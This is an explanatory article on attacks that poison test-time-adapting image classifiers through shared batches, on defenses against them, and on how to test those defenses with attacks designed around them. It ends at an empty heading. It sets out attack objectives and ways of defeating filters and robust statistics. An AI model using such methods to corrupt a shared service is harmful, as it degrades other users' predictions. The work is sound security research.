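# Defenses for test-time adaptation against malicious inputs, and how they fare against attackers who know them

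## How test-time adaptation works and where malicious inputs enter

Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates a deployed machine-learning model on the unlabeled inputs that users send it, whereas an ordinary model stays fixed after training. Adapting helps the model make fewer mistakes when current conditions differ from those in its training data. But it also means that the model's answer to one input can depend on other inputs. If a service pools inputs from many users, a malicious user can exploit this to change the answers that others get. Researchers have proposed defenses that include robust averages, input filters, and periodic resets of the model. Evaluating these defenses requires a fairly exact understanding of what TTA changes in a model, and when.

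### A classifier in the snow

An image classifier trained on clear photographs can make many more mistakes when it is snowing. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, mislabels 23.9% of the original test photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*). When heavy artificial snow was added to ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 mislabeled 83.1% of them (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*). The snow changes the statistics of the pixels, and therefore of everything the network computes from them, even though the objects in the pictures are the same. This kind of mismatch between training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

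Researchers test on artificial corruptions because they need shifts that they can repeat. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the benchmark ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, fog, blur, sensor noise and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C do the same with two collections of small images, which have 10 and 100 categories. These three benchmarks are the standard test beds for test-time adaptation and for attacks on it. They measure average performance over common kinds of damage, none of it malicious, so a good score on ImageNet-C is no evidence of safety against a person who chooses the inputs.

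An operator could handle snow by collecting snowy photographs, labeling them and retraining the model. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tent* why this often isn't possible. Whoever released the model may have withheld the training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, retraining may cost too much, and new data has no labels when it first arrives. TTA therefore uses only the source model (the trained model before any adaptation) and the stream of unlabeled inputs.

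One round of a typical TTA method goes like this:

1. A batch of inputs arrives, often 64 or 200 images in the experiments.
2. The service runs the batch through the network and recomputes, layer by layer, the averages that the network uses to normalize its internal values.
3. It computes a loss that needs no labels and moves a small subset of the weights one gradient step in the direction that lowers the loss.
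4. It returns its predictions and keeps the changed weights for the next batch.

Some methods stop after the second step and never update the weights. Others return their predictions before the gradient step, so that step can affect only later predictions.

### Recomputing the statistics

The averages belong to batch normalization, a type of layer that Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. A convolutional network turns each image into a stack of grids. Each grid, or channel, holds numbers (activations) that record how strongly one learned pattern shows up at each position. The layer puts the activations of a channel on a common scale:

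z′ = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here z is one activation, at one position in one image, and z′ is its new value. μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel's activations, which in training are computed over every position in every image of the current batch. ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns one γ and one β per channel along with its other weights. The fraction gives the number of standard deviations between z and the channel's mean, which γ then scales and β shifts.

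Whether one user's image can affect another's output depends on which images supply μ and σ². Ioffe and Szegedy computed these values from the current batch only during training. For deployment, they fixed both at values from the training data, because "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". With fixed values, other users' images don't enter the formula.

Test-time batch normalization (TeBN) gives up that property. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) normalize with batch statistics, meaning μ and σ² recomputed on each incoming batch. In their account, a shift pushes activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, and normalizing by the batch's own mean and variance brings them back. The method needs no labels or gradients, and they describe it as a one-line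 code change. Niu and colleagues found that it cut the ResNet-50's error in heavy snow from 83.1% to 65.2%. Nado and colleagues report weaker results on more natural kinds of shift than on artificial corruptions.

With TeBN, changing one image in a batch can change the outputs for the others, as a small example shows. Suppose that a channel has one activation per image, that γ is 1 and β is 0, and that ε is small enough to ignore. If five images have activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3, the variance is 2, and the activation of 4 is normalized to (4 − 3)/√2, or about 0.71. If the sender of the fifth image replaces it with one whose activation is 20, the mean becomes 6, the variance becomes 50, and the activation of 4 is normalized to (4 − 6)/√50, or about −0.28. Many networks next apply a function that sets negative values to zero, which would remove the pattern this channel had detected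 in the fourth image, even though that image hasn't changed.

A single image affects the mean less in a batch of 200 than in a smaller one. But one extreme value can still shift the mean by any amount, which is why one defense uses the median instead. The disturbance also passes from each normalization layer to the next, and the ResNet-26 used in many of the CIFAR experiments has 28 such layers.

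### A gradient step without labels

Changing the weights takes a loss, and a loss normally takes labels. TTA methods get around this by drawing the training signal from the model's own predictions. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence of the prediction. A pseudo-label is the class with that largest probability, which the method then treats as if it were the true label. (A "soft" pseudo-label keeps the whole list of probabilities.) Entropy measures how widely the prediction spreads over the classes:

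H = −Σ p · log p

where p is the probability of one class and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), a 90/10 split has 0.33, and complete certainty has 0.

Entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling are the two widely used choices of loss in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of the field. The best-known entropy method is TENT, from Wang and colleagues. It recomputes μ and σ² on every batch, as TeBN does, and then adjusts only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers:

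γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ  and  β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β

with H as the average entropy over the batch and η as the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. The restriction is deliberate, since the weights are the only trace of the training data that the service still has, and when Wang and colleagues let TENT change all of them it never beat the unadapted model.

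Wang and colleagues found that more confident predictions, meaning those with lower entropy, are more often right, even on corrupted images. On CIFAR10-C at the highest severity, with adaptation over the whole test set before scoring, they measured an error of 40.8% for the source model, 17.3% with recomputed statistics alone, 15.7% with pseudo-labels and 14.3% with TENT. The link between confidence and accuracy is only a tendency, however, and the loss does not measure whether a confident prediction is correct. Even without an attacker, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when they moved a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

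TENT also needs a batch. Minimizing the entropy of one prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Wang and colleagues avoid this by optimizing the same γ and β over many predictions at once. This is a sensible safeguard, but it also lets every input in the batch affect parameters that the service will apply to all users.

Niu and colleagues found that in heavy snow, TENT had an error of 52.9%, against 65.2% for recomputing the statistics without changing the weights. When they returned the weights to their source values after every batch, TENT's error rose to 66.4%, slightly worse than never changing them. So in this case practically the whole benefit of the gradient steps came from carrying them over from batch to batch. This is a problem for defending TENT, because the harm from malicious inputs can carry over in the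 same way.

A defense may have a higher error in one paper than a rival has in another only because it was tested on more severe image corruption. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) used severity 3 and reports an error of 47.79% for TeBN on ImageNet-C with no attack. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), whose analysis uses severity 5, reports a corresponding error of 66.62%.

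### Two routes from one input to another

A frozen model's prediction for an input x depends only on x and the weights, but with TTA it also depends on the rest of the batch and on every earlier batch that changed the weights. Wu and colleagues, who published the first attack on TTA, trace the risk to recomputing the statistics and updating the parameters. A malicious input can affect the predictions for other inputs through either operation.

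In the statistics route, a malicious input shifts the batch's μ and σ². This changes the normalized activations of every other input in the batch, and some of those inputs get a different label. The attacker's input has to be in the same batch as the victim's. The effect is immediate but short-lived under TeBN, because the service recomputes μ and σ² for the next batch. Some methods keep a running average of the statistics instead, so the malicious input still has some effect on later batches.

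Malicious inputs can affect the model's weights through the gradient. Each input contributes to the loss, the gradient of the loss changes γ and β, and the service uses the new values on later batches, whoever sent them. The victim may therefore arrive long after the attacker has left. Each gradient step starts where the last one ended, so small changes can add up, even without an attacker. Niu and colleagues ran TENT through ImageNet-C's corruption types one after another without ever restoring the weights. Although every input was benign, accuracy fell rapidly after the first three types, eventually to 0%, on both corrupted and clean images. An attacker who chooses inputs to move the weights in a particular direction would presumably depend less on chance to cause damage.

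Whether the weight route affects the current batch depends on the order of operations. TENT by default returns its predictions before the gradient step, so the update first affects the next batch. Wu and colleagues instead describe services that update before they answer, so the weight route affects the current batch too. The two routes also interact. TENT computes its entropy from activations already normalized with the batch statistics, so a malicious input that distorts the statistics also distorts what the benign inputs contribute to the gradient.

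These attacks differ from the familiar adversarial example, an input with a small, carefully computed alteration that makes a model mislabel it. If the model is frozen, that alteration doesn't affect the labels other users get. Under TTA, an attacker can change the label of a victim's photograph without altering the photograph. The most similar older attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a training set. But poisoning requires access to the training data, whereas attacking TTA requires only the ability to submit inputs, which a public service gives everyone.

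*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a setting where malicious inputs are a practical concern. A shared service combines inputs from several sources into one batch, and together these inputs affect the model's update and the predictions for the batch. The attacker submits their own inputs but can't see or modify anyone else's.

An operator can avoid the risk in two ways, but both reduce accuracy. The first is to freeze the statistics and the weights, which blocks both routes of attack but returns the error in the snow test to 83.1%. The second is to adapt to one input at a time. Wu and colleagues point out that such methods avoid the risk because they predict each input independently, but usually perform worse than methods that use a batch. One of them, MEMO, adapts to many altered copies of a single image. In the snow test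 of Niu and colleagues, its error was 74.7%, worse than recomputing the statistics alone, and it needed 64 backward passes through the network for every image.

For anyone who wants to keep adapting on shared batches, the first question about a defense is which route it protects. Resetting γ and β to their source values after every batch stops malicious inputs from affecting later batches through the weights, but it does not protect the statistics route. A more robust estimate of μ and σ² does protect that route, though each malicious input still adds its own term to the gradient.

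## The attacks used to test the defenses

Four attacks come up repeatedly in research on defending TTA. They differ in how much the attacker knows and which of the two routes the attacker exploits, so a defense can do well against one and fail against another.

A white-box attacker sees the model's current weights, whereas a grey-box attacker knows only its architecture and original weights. In an instant attack, researchers put the malicious inputs into one batch and measure the effect on that same batch. In a cumulative attack, malicious inputs arrive in many batches, so their effects can add up.

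### Designing images for a particular batch

Wu and colleagues named their 2023 attack the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). In its main form, which is targeted, the attacker picks one benign image and a wrong label, and tries to make the model give the image that label. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that work. In the indiscriminate form, the attacker tries to raise the error rate on all benign images.

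Suppose that a batch consists of benign images B and malicious images M, and that the attacker can design M freely. In the targeted form, the attacker looks for the M that minimizes

−log p(w | v; θ′)

where v is the victim's image, w is the chosen wrong label, and θ′ is the model after it has adapted to M and B together. The value falls as the model becomes more confident in the wrong label. In the indiscriminate form, the attacker maximizes the same kind of loss, computed on the correct labels of all the benign images.

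This is hard to solve because θ′ depends on M through both the batch statistics and the gradient step, so the attacker's optimization contains the model's own. Since TTA methods usually take a single small step per batch, Wu and colleagues remove the inner optimization by treating the updated γ and β as equal to the current ones. Only μ and σ² then depend on M, and the attacker can compute those directly. The simplified attack worked about as well as the full one, and sometimes better, and it doesn't require knowing which TTA method the service runs.

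The approximation matters for testing defenses because the simplified attack works only through the batch-normalization statistics. Wu and colleagues ran most of their defense experiments on TeBN, which has no gradient step, and warn that testing on methods that also update weights could give "a false sense of robustness".

DIA's attacker has the model's current weights and can read every benign image in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but has no access to the training data. In the main tests, the malicious images could contain any valid pixel values, so they didn't have to look like ordinary photographs.

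With that much access, the attacker needed few images on ImageNet-C. When 10 images in a batch of 200 were malicious (5%), the attack success rate was between 92.80% and 99.47% across six TTA methods. With 5 malicious images, it was between 57.87% and 80.80%. On CIFAR-10-C, which was harder to attack, 5% malicious images gave a success rate of only 23% to 26%, and the attacker needed 20% of the batch to get above 80% against every method. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more normalization layers are easier to attack. Against TeBN on CIFAR-10-C, the success rate was 92.80% for a ResNet-26, which has 28 such layers, and 79.07% for VGG-19, which has 16.

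The indiscriminate attack raised TENT's error rate on benign ImageNet-C images from 45.45% to 75.01% when 10% of the batch was malicious.

Wu and colleagues then tried to make the attack less conspicuous. One version added a term to the attacker's loss to keep the predictions for the other benign images correct. On CIFAR-10-C, with 20% malicious images, it still succeeded more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the other images fell by only about 2 percentage points. Another version limited the change in each pixel value to 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is almost invisible. The attacker then needed 32 malicious images instead of 16 to reach nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C. Inspecting the inputs by eye or checking overall accuracy would probably not reveal such an attack.

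### Attacking without the correct labels

DIA's indiscriminate form requires the attacker to know the correct labels of other users' images, which the service itself doesn't have. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that even an insider would see only the model's predictions. When they gave DIA those predictions instead of the correct labels, TENT's error rate on CIFAR10-C rose only from 19.72% to 20.67%, compared with 33.62% when the attacker had the labels.

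Their replacement, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), relies on the way a trained classifier arranges its features, the activations just before its last layer. Inputs of the same class tend to have features that cluster around a class average, and the class averages lie at roughly equal distances from the overall average. The attacker designs the malicious images to maximize

D_class − D_all + p · D_change

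summed over the benign images in the batch. D_class is the distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class, and D_all is the distance to the average of the whole batch. D_change is the distance between the image's features before and after adaptation, and p is the probability that the model gives its predicted class. Maximizing the sum moves benign images out of their clusters, toward the common center, and away from where they started. None of this takes a correct label.

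When the attacker controlled 20% of a batch of 200, with the same limit of 8 brightness levels, FCA raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR10-C to 37.95%, higher than DIA achieved with the labels. Most of the effect came from D_change, which alone raised the error rate to 33.11%. Rifat and colleagues found FCA slightly weaker than DIA with labels against TENT on CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C.

FCA is therefore an instant attack like DIA, and its attacker still sees the other images in the batch. Rifat and colleagues also tested a grey-box version, in which the attacker has only the source model's weights, and TENT's error rate was still 35.98%. TeBN never changes the source model's weights, so this restriction should not weaken the attack on it. Yet its reported error rate falls from 38.87% to 36.03%, which suggests that a gap of two or three points between methods in such a comparison may not mean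 much.

### Poisoning the model from outside

An attacker outside the service would normally see neither the model's weights nor other users' images. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes such an attacker. In its test-time poisoning attacks (TePA), the attacker knows which TTA method the service runs and has data that resembles the model's training set, but doesn't know the model's architecture or weights and doesn't use its answers.

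The attacker trains a surrogate, a separate model on which they can compute gradients, and designs images that confuse it. This relies on transfer: images that confuse one network often confuse another. In the experiments, the surrogate for attacking TENT was a VGG-11 network trained on images from ImageNet, while the models under attack were ResNets trained on CIFAR. For each ordinary image x, the attacker looks for the small change δ that maximizes

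H(f(x + δ))

where f is the surrogate's list of class probabilities and H is its entropy. By default, no pixel value could change by more than 32 levels out of 255. TENT's gradient step tries to make the model more confident about every input, including these images, on which it has no clear answer. High-entropy inputs also tend to produce large gradients, so they can move γ and β a long way.

Cong and colleagues also attacked three other methods. One was DUA, which updates a running average of the normalization statistics. They needed no surrogate to attack it, only images with random noise added. Another was test-time training (TTT), which rotates each incoming image and updates the network by having it predict the angle of rotation. To attack TTT, the attacker maximizes the loss on the rotation task. In their best-known result, ten poisoned images cut the accuracy of a model using TTT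 from 76.20% to 41.83%.

Adapting to one input at a time removes the risk only if the service also discards each update before the next user's input. TTT processes single images, so no victim shares a batch with the attacker. But the version that Cong and colleagues tested keeps the updated weights for the next image, so a malicious image can still affect predictions for later users.

To measure the damage from TePA, Cong and colleagues fed the model poisoned inputs and then tested it on 1,000 fixed images that were not in the attacker's batches, restoring it to its poisoned state after each prediction. This test therefore measures lasting changes to the model, whereas tests of DIA in its usual form measure a disturbance within one batch. Cong and colleagues also tried four countermeasures, including adversarial training, and judged none of them effective.

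### Poisoning a stream in progress

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both attacks rest on assumptions that could exaggerate the danger. They propose a protocol, Realistic Test-Time Data Poisoning (RTTDP), in which the attacker must be grey-box, have no access to other users' inputs, and attack during adaptation, not before it. They classify DIA as failing the first two criteria. TePA fails the third because its poisoned inputs reach the model before the clean ones.

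That last judgment is a little harsh, because it fits the main experiments of Cong and colleagues better than the attack itself. In their threat model, the attacker can't control the order in which inputs arrive, and the model may already have adapted to an unknown number of inputs. They also tested a stream with a poisoning ratio of 0.1, which lowered a TTT model's accuracy by 6.13 points.

Under RTTDP, the attacker has to deal with a model that keeps changing. An attacker on a frozen model can query it many times and refine an image, but a TTA model may change with every query. Su and colleagues therefore have the attacker keep a surrogate that follows the service's model. It starts as a copy of the source model. Each time the attacker submits a poisoned batch, the service returns its class probabilities, and the attacker trains the surrogate to reproduce them by minimizing

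½ · [Σ p · log(p/q) + Σ q · log(q/p)]

where p is the service's probability for a class, q is the surrogate's, and each sum runs over the classes. This value is zero when the two lists agree. The method needs a service that returns probabilities and not just a label, which is more information than TePA's attacker uses.

In the strongest attack tested on TENT, images designed using the surrogate raised the error rate on CIFAR10-C to 73.86%, and images designed using the real current weights raised it to 73.62%. Attacks using a surrogate fixed at the source weights raised it to at most 63.00%. Keeping the current weights secret gave TENT practically no protection in this test.

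The second difficulty is that the attacker can't see the victims' images. The attacker can instead target clean images of their own, placed in the same batch as the poisoned ones. Su and colleagues found that this tends to produce poisoned images that work by distorting the batch statistics. The distortion affects only that batch, so it would do little harm to real victims' images that arrive in another.

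They instead design poisoned images that the model itself gets wrong, with a constraint on the features. For each normalization layer, they summarize an image's features by their mean and covariance, and they penalize any difference between the poisoned image and its clean original. The attacker minimizes

attack loss + λ · (difference in features, averaged over layers)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that if poisoned images produce much the same features as ordinary ones in the earlier layers, whatever the model wrongly learns from them should carry over to ordinary images.

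Su and colleagues combine this constraint with either of two attack losses:

- **Notch High Entropy (NHE)** pushes the model toward giving the correct class a probability of zero and splitting the rest evenly among the wrong classes. With ten classes, each wrong class gets 11.1%. TePA's objective also produces high entropy, but it doesn't guarantee that the most likely class is a wrong one.
- **Balanced Low Entropy (BLE)** makes the model confidently wrong. The attacker assigns each class a different wrong class, favoring pairs that the model already tends to confuse. Without this balance, most poisoned images would end up in one class, and some TTA methods give less weight to inputs from an over-represented class.

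The two losses suit attacks on different adaptation methods. NHE produces large gradients in a method like TENT that learns from every input, but a filter that discards uncertain inputs could catch it. BLE is meant to get past such a filter. The feature constraint matters much more for BLE than for NHE. Against TENT on CIFAR10-C, adding the constraint to BLE raised the error rate from 20.22%, barely above the 19.72% with no attack, to 54.07%. Adding it to NHE raised the error rate only from 72.77% to 73.86%.

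### Did earlier work overstate the risk?

Su and colleagues conclude that TTA methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. When they adapted the older attacks to their protocol, DIA raised TENT's error rate on CIFAR10-C from 19.72% to only 26.04%, and TePA raised it to 33.78%. The error rates of some methods that average their weights over time barely changed under any of the attacks.

But Su and colleagues removed much of what DIA depends on when they adapted it, replacing the current weights with the source model's and the victims' images with half of the attacker's own. The low figure shows that DIA depends on inside information, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an outsider can do serious damage. Their own attack, under the same three criteria, raised TENT's error rate to 73.86%. The unadapted source model's error rate was 43.81%, so the operator would have done much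 better not to adapt at all. I think the results support a narrower conclusion, that the earlier attacks weaken without privileged access and that some TTA methods resist the new ones, but plain TENT does not.

That figure also depends on settings that favor the attacker. By default, the attacker poisoned half of the inputs in the stream and could change a pixel value by up to 0.3 of its full range, or about 77 levels out of 255. Su and colleagues note that the added noise was harder to notice because the images were already heavily corrupted. With 10% of the stream poisoned, NHE raised TENT's error rate from 20.72% to 39.20%, while BLE raised it only to 22.44%. With 20% poisoned, the error rate was 62.19% under NHE and 27.60% under BLE.

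Results on the other two benchmarks are less clear-cut. On ImageNet-C, NHE raised TENT's error rate from 63.49% to 78.03%, still below the source model's 82.08%. On CIFAR100-C, NHE raised TENT's error rate to 92.08%, but the rate was already 60.25% without an attack, compared with 46.23% for the source model. Ordinary adversarial examples in the same stream lowered TENT's error rate to 42.36%. The error rate under attack is a poor measure of an attack's effect when the method already fails without one.

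### Comparing results across protocols

*R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that needs no access to the weights, other users' inputs or the source data, but it aims only to worsen performance on at least one class. Nguyen and Nguyen propose a targeted attack that affects only inputs carrying a trigger chosen by the attacker. The four attacks described above compare as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | When malicious inputs arrive | Share controlled | Limit on pixel changes | Measure |
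|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, Wu and colleagues | Current weights and the benign images in the batch, plus their labels for the indiscriminate form | In the victims' batch | 2.5–20% of a batch of 200 in the main tests | None in the main tests | Attack success rate, or error rate on benign images |
| FCA, Rifat and colleagues | Current weights and the benign images in the batch, without labels | In the victims' batch | 20% of a batch of 200 by default | 8/255 | Error rate on benign images |
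| TePA, Cong and colleagues | The TTA method and data similar to the training set | Before the evaluation images in the main tests | 10 images in the best-known result | 32/255 by default | Accuracy on 1,000 fixed images |
| RTTDP, Su and colleagues | Architecture, source weights and the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs | Between benign batches, during adaptation | 50% of the stream by default | About 77/255 | Error rate on benign images |

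The timing of the attack largely determines which route a test covers. In RTTDP, the poisoned images arrive between the benign batches. TENT recomputes μ and σ² for every batch, so they can affect later users only through γ and β. The simplified form of DIA exploits only μ and σ². Resetting the weights after every batch would therefore block RTTDP's effect on TENT but not this form of DIA, and robust statistics might do the reverse.

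The reported success rates also measure different things, so they can't be used to judge which attack is stronger. Su and colleagues' attack success rate of 73.86% is the error rate on benign images, which includes images that TENT would have got wrong without the attack. Wu and colleagues' rate of over 92% counts an attempt as successful only if one chosen image received one chosen label.

Even the same attack gives different results in different papers. Wu and colleagues report that the indiscriminate form of DIA raises TENT's error rate on CIFAR10-C by 16.5 percentage points, while Rifat and colleagues report 13.9 and Su and colleagues 6.3. The attacker in Su and colleagues' test controlled the largest share of the inputs but raised the error rate least, because it had neither the current weights nor the victims' images.

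Matching baselines don't make attack results from different papers directly comparable. Rifat and colleagues and Su and colleagues both report an error rate of 19.72% for TENT on CIFAR10-C without an attack, but Rifat and colleagues used a ResNet-32 and all five levels of corruption, while Su and colleagues used a WideResNet-28 and only the most severe level. TePA's high-entropy objective raised the error rate to 20.81% in the first setting, where it acted on a single batch, and to 33.78% in the second, where the poison could accumulate.

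## What a defense-aware evaluation requires

DIA's attacker designs images that shift a mean and a variance. If the service replaces the mean with a median, the same images will probably do less damage, but there are two possible reasons for that. Perhaps no malicious images can do much damage to the defended model. Or perhaps other images can, and the attacker never looked for them. Only in the first case has the operator gained real protection. To tell the two apart, researchers need a defense-aware attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defense. (The literature calls it an adaptive attack, but the phrase has nothing to do with test-time adaptation.)

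Researchers studying ordinary adversarial examples ran into this problem years before anyone proposed a defense for TTA, and many defenses that looked strong turned out to be weak.

### Searches that fail for the wrong reason

An attacker usually finds malicious images by gradient search, which means computing how each pixel affects the loss, changing the pixels slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeating. Some defenses make this search fail even though damaging images still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference whose inventors claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six completely and one partially.

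They found three causes. A defense may contain an operation with no useful derivative, it may involve randomness, or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. To get around the first, the attacker can use a smooth stand-in. Suppose that a defense cleans each image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f. The attacker runs g unchanged to get the model's real output, and replaces it with a similar, smooth function only when computing the gradient. If g barely changes the image, the attacker can ignore it in that step:

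∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is then slightly wrong, but the search still finds adversarial examples over many steps. The attacker deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a failed search: an attacker with less information does better than one with more, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient search missed, or a much larger limit on pixel changes doesn't raise the success rate.

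### Why a defense-aware test can still mislead

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some defense-aware test, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen of these defenses and circumvented all of them in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one.

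Two of the thirteen resemble defenses for TTA. One, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Like a median, it depends on the rank order of the activations, so the output jumps when two of them swap places. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%.

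The other is a detector that rejects an input if adding noise changes its class scores too much. Like entropy filters in TTA, it compares a number with a threshold. Its inventors claimed that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues then designed images whose class scores, with noise added, matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of them.

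### Defenses that compute at test time

Defenses that run their own optimization on each input are harder to test because they change the model or the input after the attacker has acted. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. Seven alter the input before classifying it, while SODEF and closed-loop control alter the network's internal activations.

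| Defense | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Same model without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Online adversarial purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
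| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adaptive denoising purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The pixel limit was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% for that defense by reproducing the original attack, for which the defense's inventors had reported 50%. Five of the nine models were already robust without the defense, and the defense improved none of them. It also made classification 2 to 518 times slower.

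The new attacks accounted for as much of each defense's computation as possible. Online adversarial purification cleans an image in several gradient steps, so the attacker averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images. For closed-loop control, the attacker let the defense compute its corrections, held them fixed, and took the gradient through the final pass. This change alone lowered the accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a better optimizer lowered it further to 5.6%.

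One of the original errors was simpler and came from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that returns the unaltered image whenever it fails to fool the model. Researchers who ran it on a robust model and passed the results to the defended version were therefore testing mostly clean images. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on those images, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used the most damaging image found in each case, whether or not it had fooled the robust model. The same mistake would be easy to make in TTA, where a malicious image may be useful to the attacker even if the model labels it correctly.

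### Attacking a model that learns from the attack

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, studied defenses that are closer to TTA because most of them train on the test inputs. Images that fool the current model may fail against the model that has just learned from them. Their first attempt to deal with this, the fixed-point attack, repeats the defense's own updating:

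1. Design images that fool the current model.
2. Run the defense's update on those images to get a new model.
3. Design images that fool the new model, and repeat.
4. Keep the images that do the most damage to the model that was updated on them.

This can go in circles, because each set of images is aimed at a model that the next update replaces. Their stronger attack, Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA), therefore looks for images that fool every model produced so far. In one version, the attacker maximizes

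(1/n) · Σ L(F, U)

where U is the set of malicious images, L is the attacker's loss, and the sum runs over the n models F collected up to that point. Images that fool all of these are more likely to fool the next one too.

Chen and colleagues tested the following defenses on CIFAR-10. RMC retrains the model on stored examples that resemble the input. DENT, which is related to TENT, minimizes entropy by adjusting a separate γ and β for each input. DANN trains a new model whose features are similar for training and test images. TADV repeats adversarial training from scratch for each batch.

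| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack, designed on a static model | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Static model under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary starting model | 94.20% | 8.00% | 0.00% |
| RMC, adversarially trained starting model | 77.90% | 39.60% | 44.30% |
| DENT, on the most robust of seven models | 64.40% | 59.30% | 58.00% |
| DANN | 66.61% | 5.53% | 0.00% |
| TADV | 72.12% | 54.12% | 45.29% |

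GMSA was essential against DANN, which still had an accuracy of 53.98% under the fixed-point attack. Against DENT, repeating the updates hardly mattered. Attacking the static model lowered DENT's accuracy to 59.50% when the attacker looked for images that the model got wrong with high confidence, probably because minimizing entropy only reinforces a confident mistake. DENT's accuracy was 78.80% when Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on it directly, so its apparent gain of about 20 points over the static model was almost entirely an artifact of the test.

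Even that small gain depended on the order of the inputs. When the attacker collected up to 256 images and sorted them by label before submitting them in batches, DENT's accuracy fell to 50.30%, well below the static model's.

TADV is the only encouraging result. It draws new random numbers for training after the attacker has submitted the images, so the attacker can't reproduce the model that will classify them. But it requires adversarial training for every batch, which takes more computation than most services could spare.

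Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron, which refuses to classify inputs that look different from its training data. On traffic signs, it rejected adversarial examples from one standard attack but accepted those from another, whose changes were barely visible. It also rejected every photograph they had brightened slightly, although the classifier was 98.90% accurate on those. A filter can therefore let attacks through and still reject many legitimate inputs that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

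### The victims are different

In all of this work, the defense is meant to protect the input that the attacker altered, whereas attacks on TTA harm other users. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, three of the static models had 0.0% accuracy under attack, yet a frozen model of that kind protects other users completely.

The accuracies in the tables above therefore don't predict how well any defense would protect the other users of a shared service. What carries over is the method for testing one. Applied to TTA, it gives five checks:

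1. Optimize through the robust statistic. An attack that still targets the mean shows only that images designed to move a mean don't move a median much, which hardly anyone would doubt.
2. Optimize through the filter, with a smooth stand-in for its hard threshold. Without this, a filter can seem to stop attackers when it stops only those who ignored it.
3. Optimize through the weight update. DIA's simplified form leaves this out, so a defense that protects only the statistics route can look complete.
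4. Run the attack over a stream longer than the averaging or reset period. In a shorter test, a defense that merely delays the damage looks the same as one that prevents it.
5. Confirm that the defense-aware attack does at least as much damage as the plain one. If it does less, the optimization has probably failed, and the researcher may mistake that failure for robustness.

### Carrying out the checks

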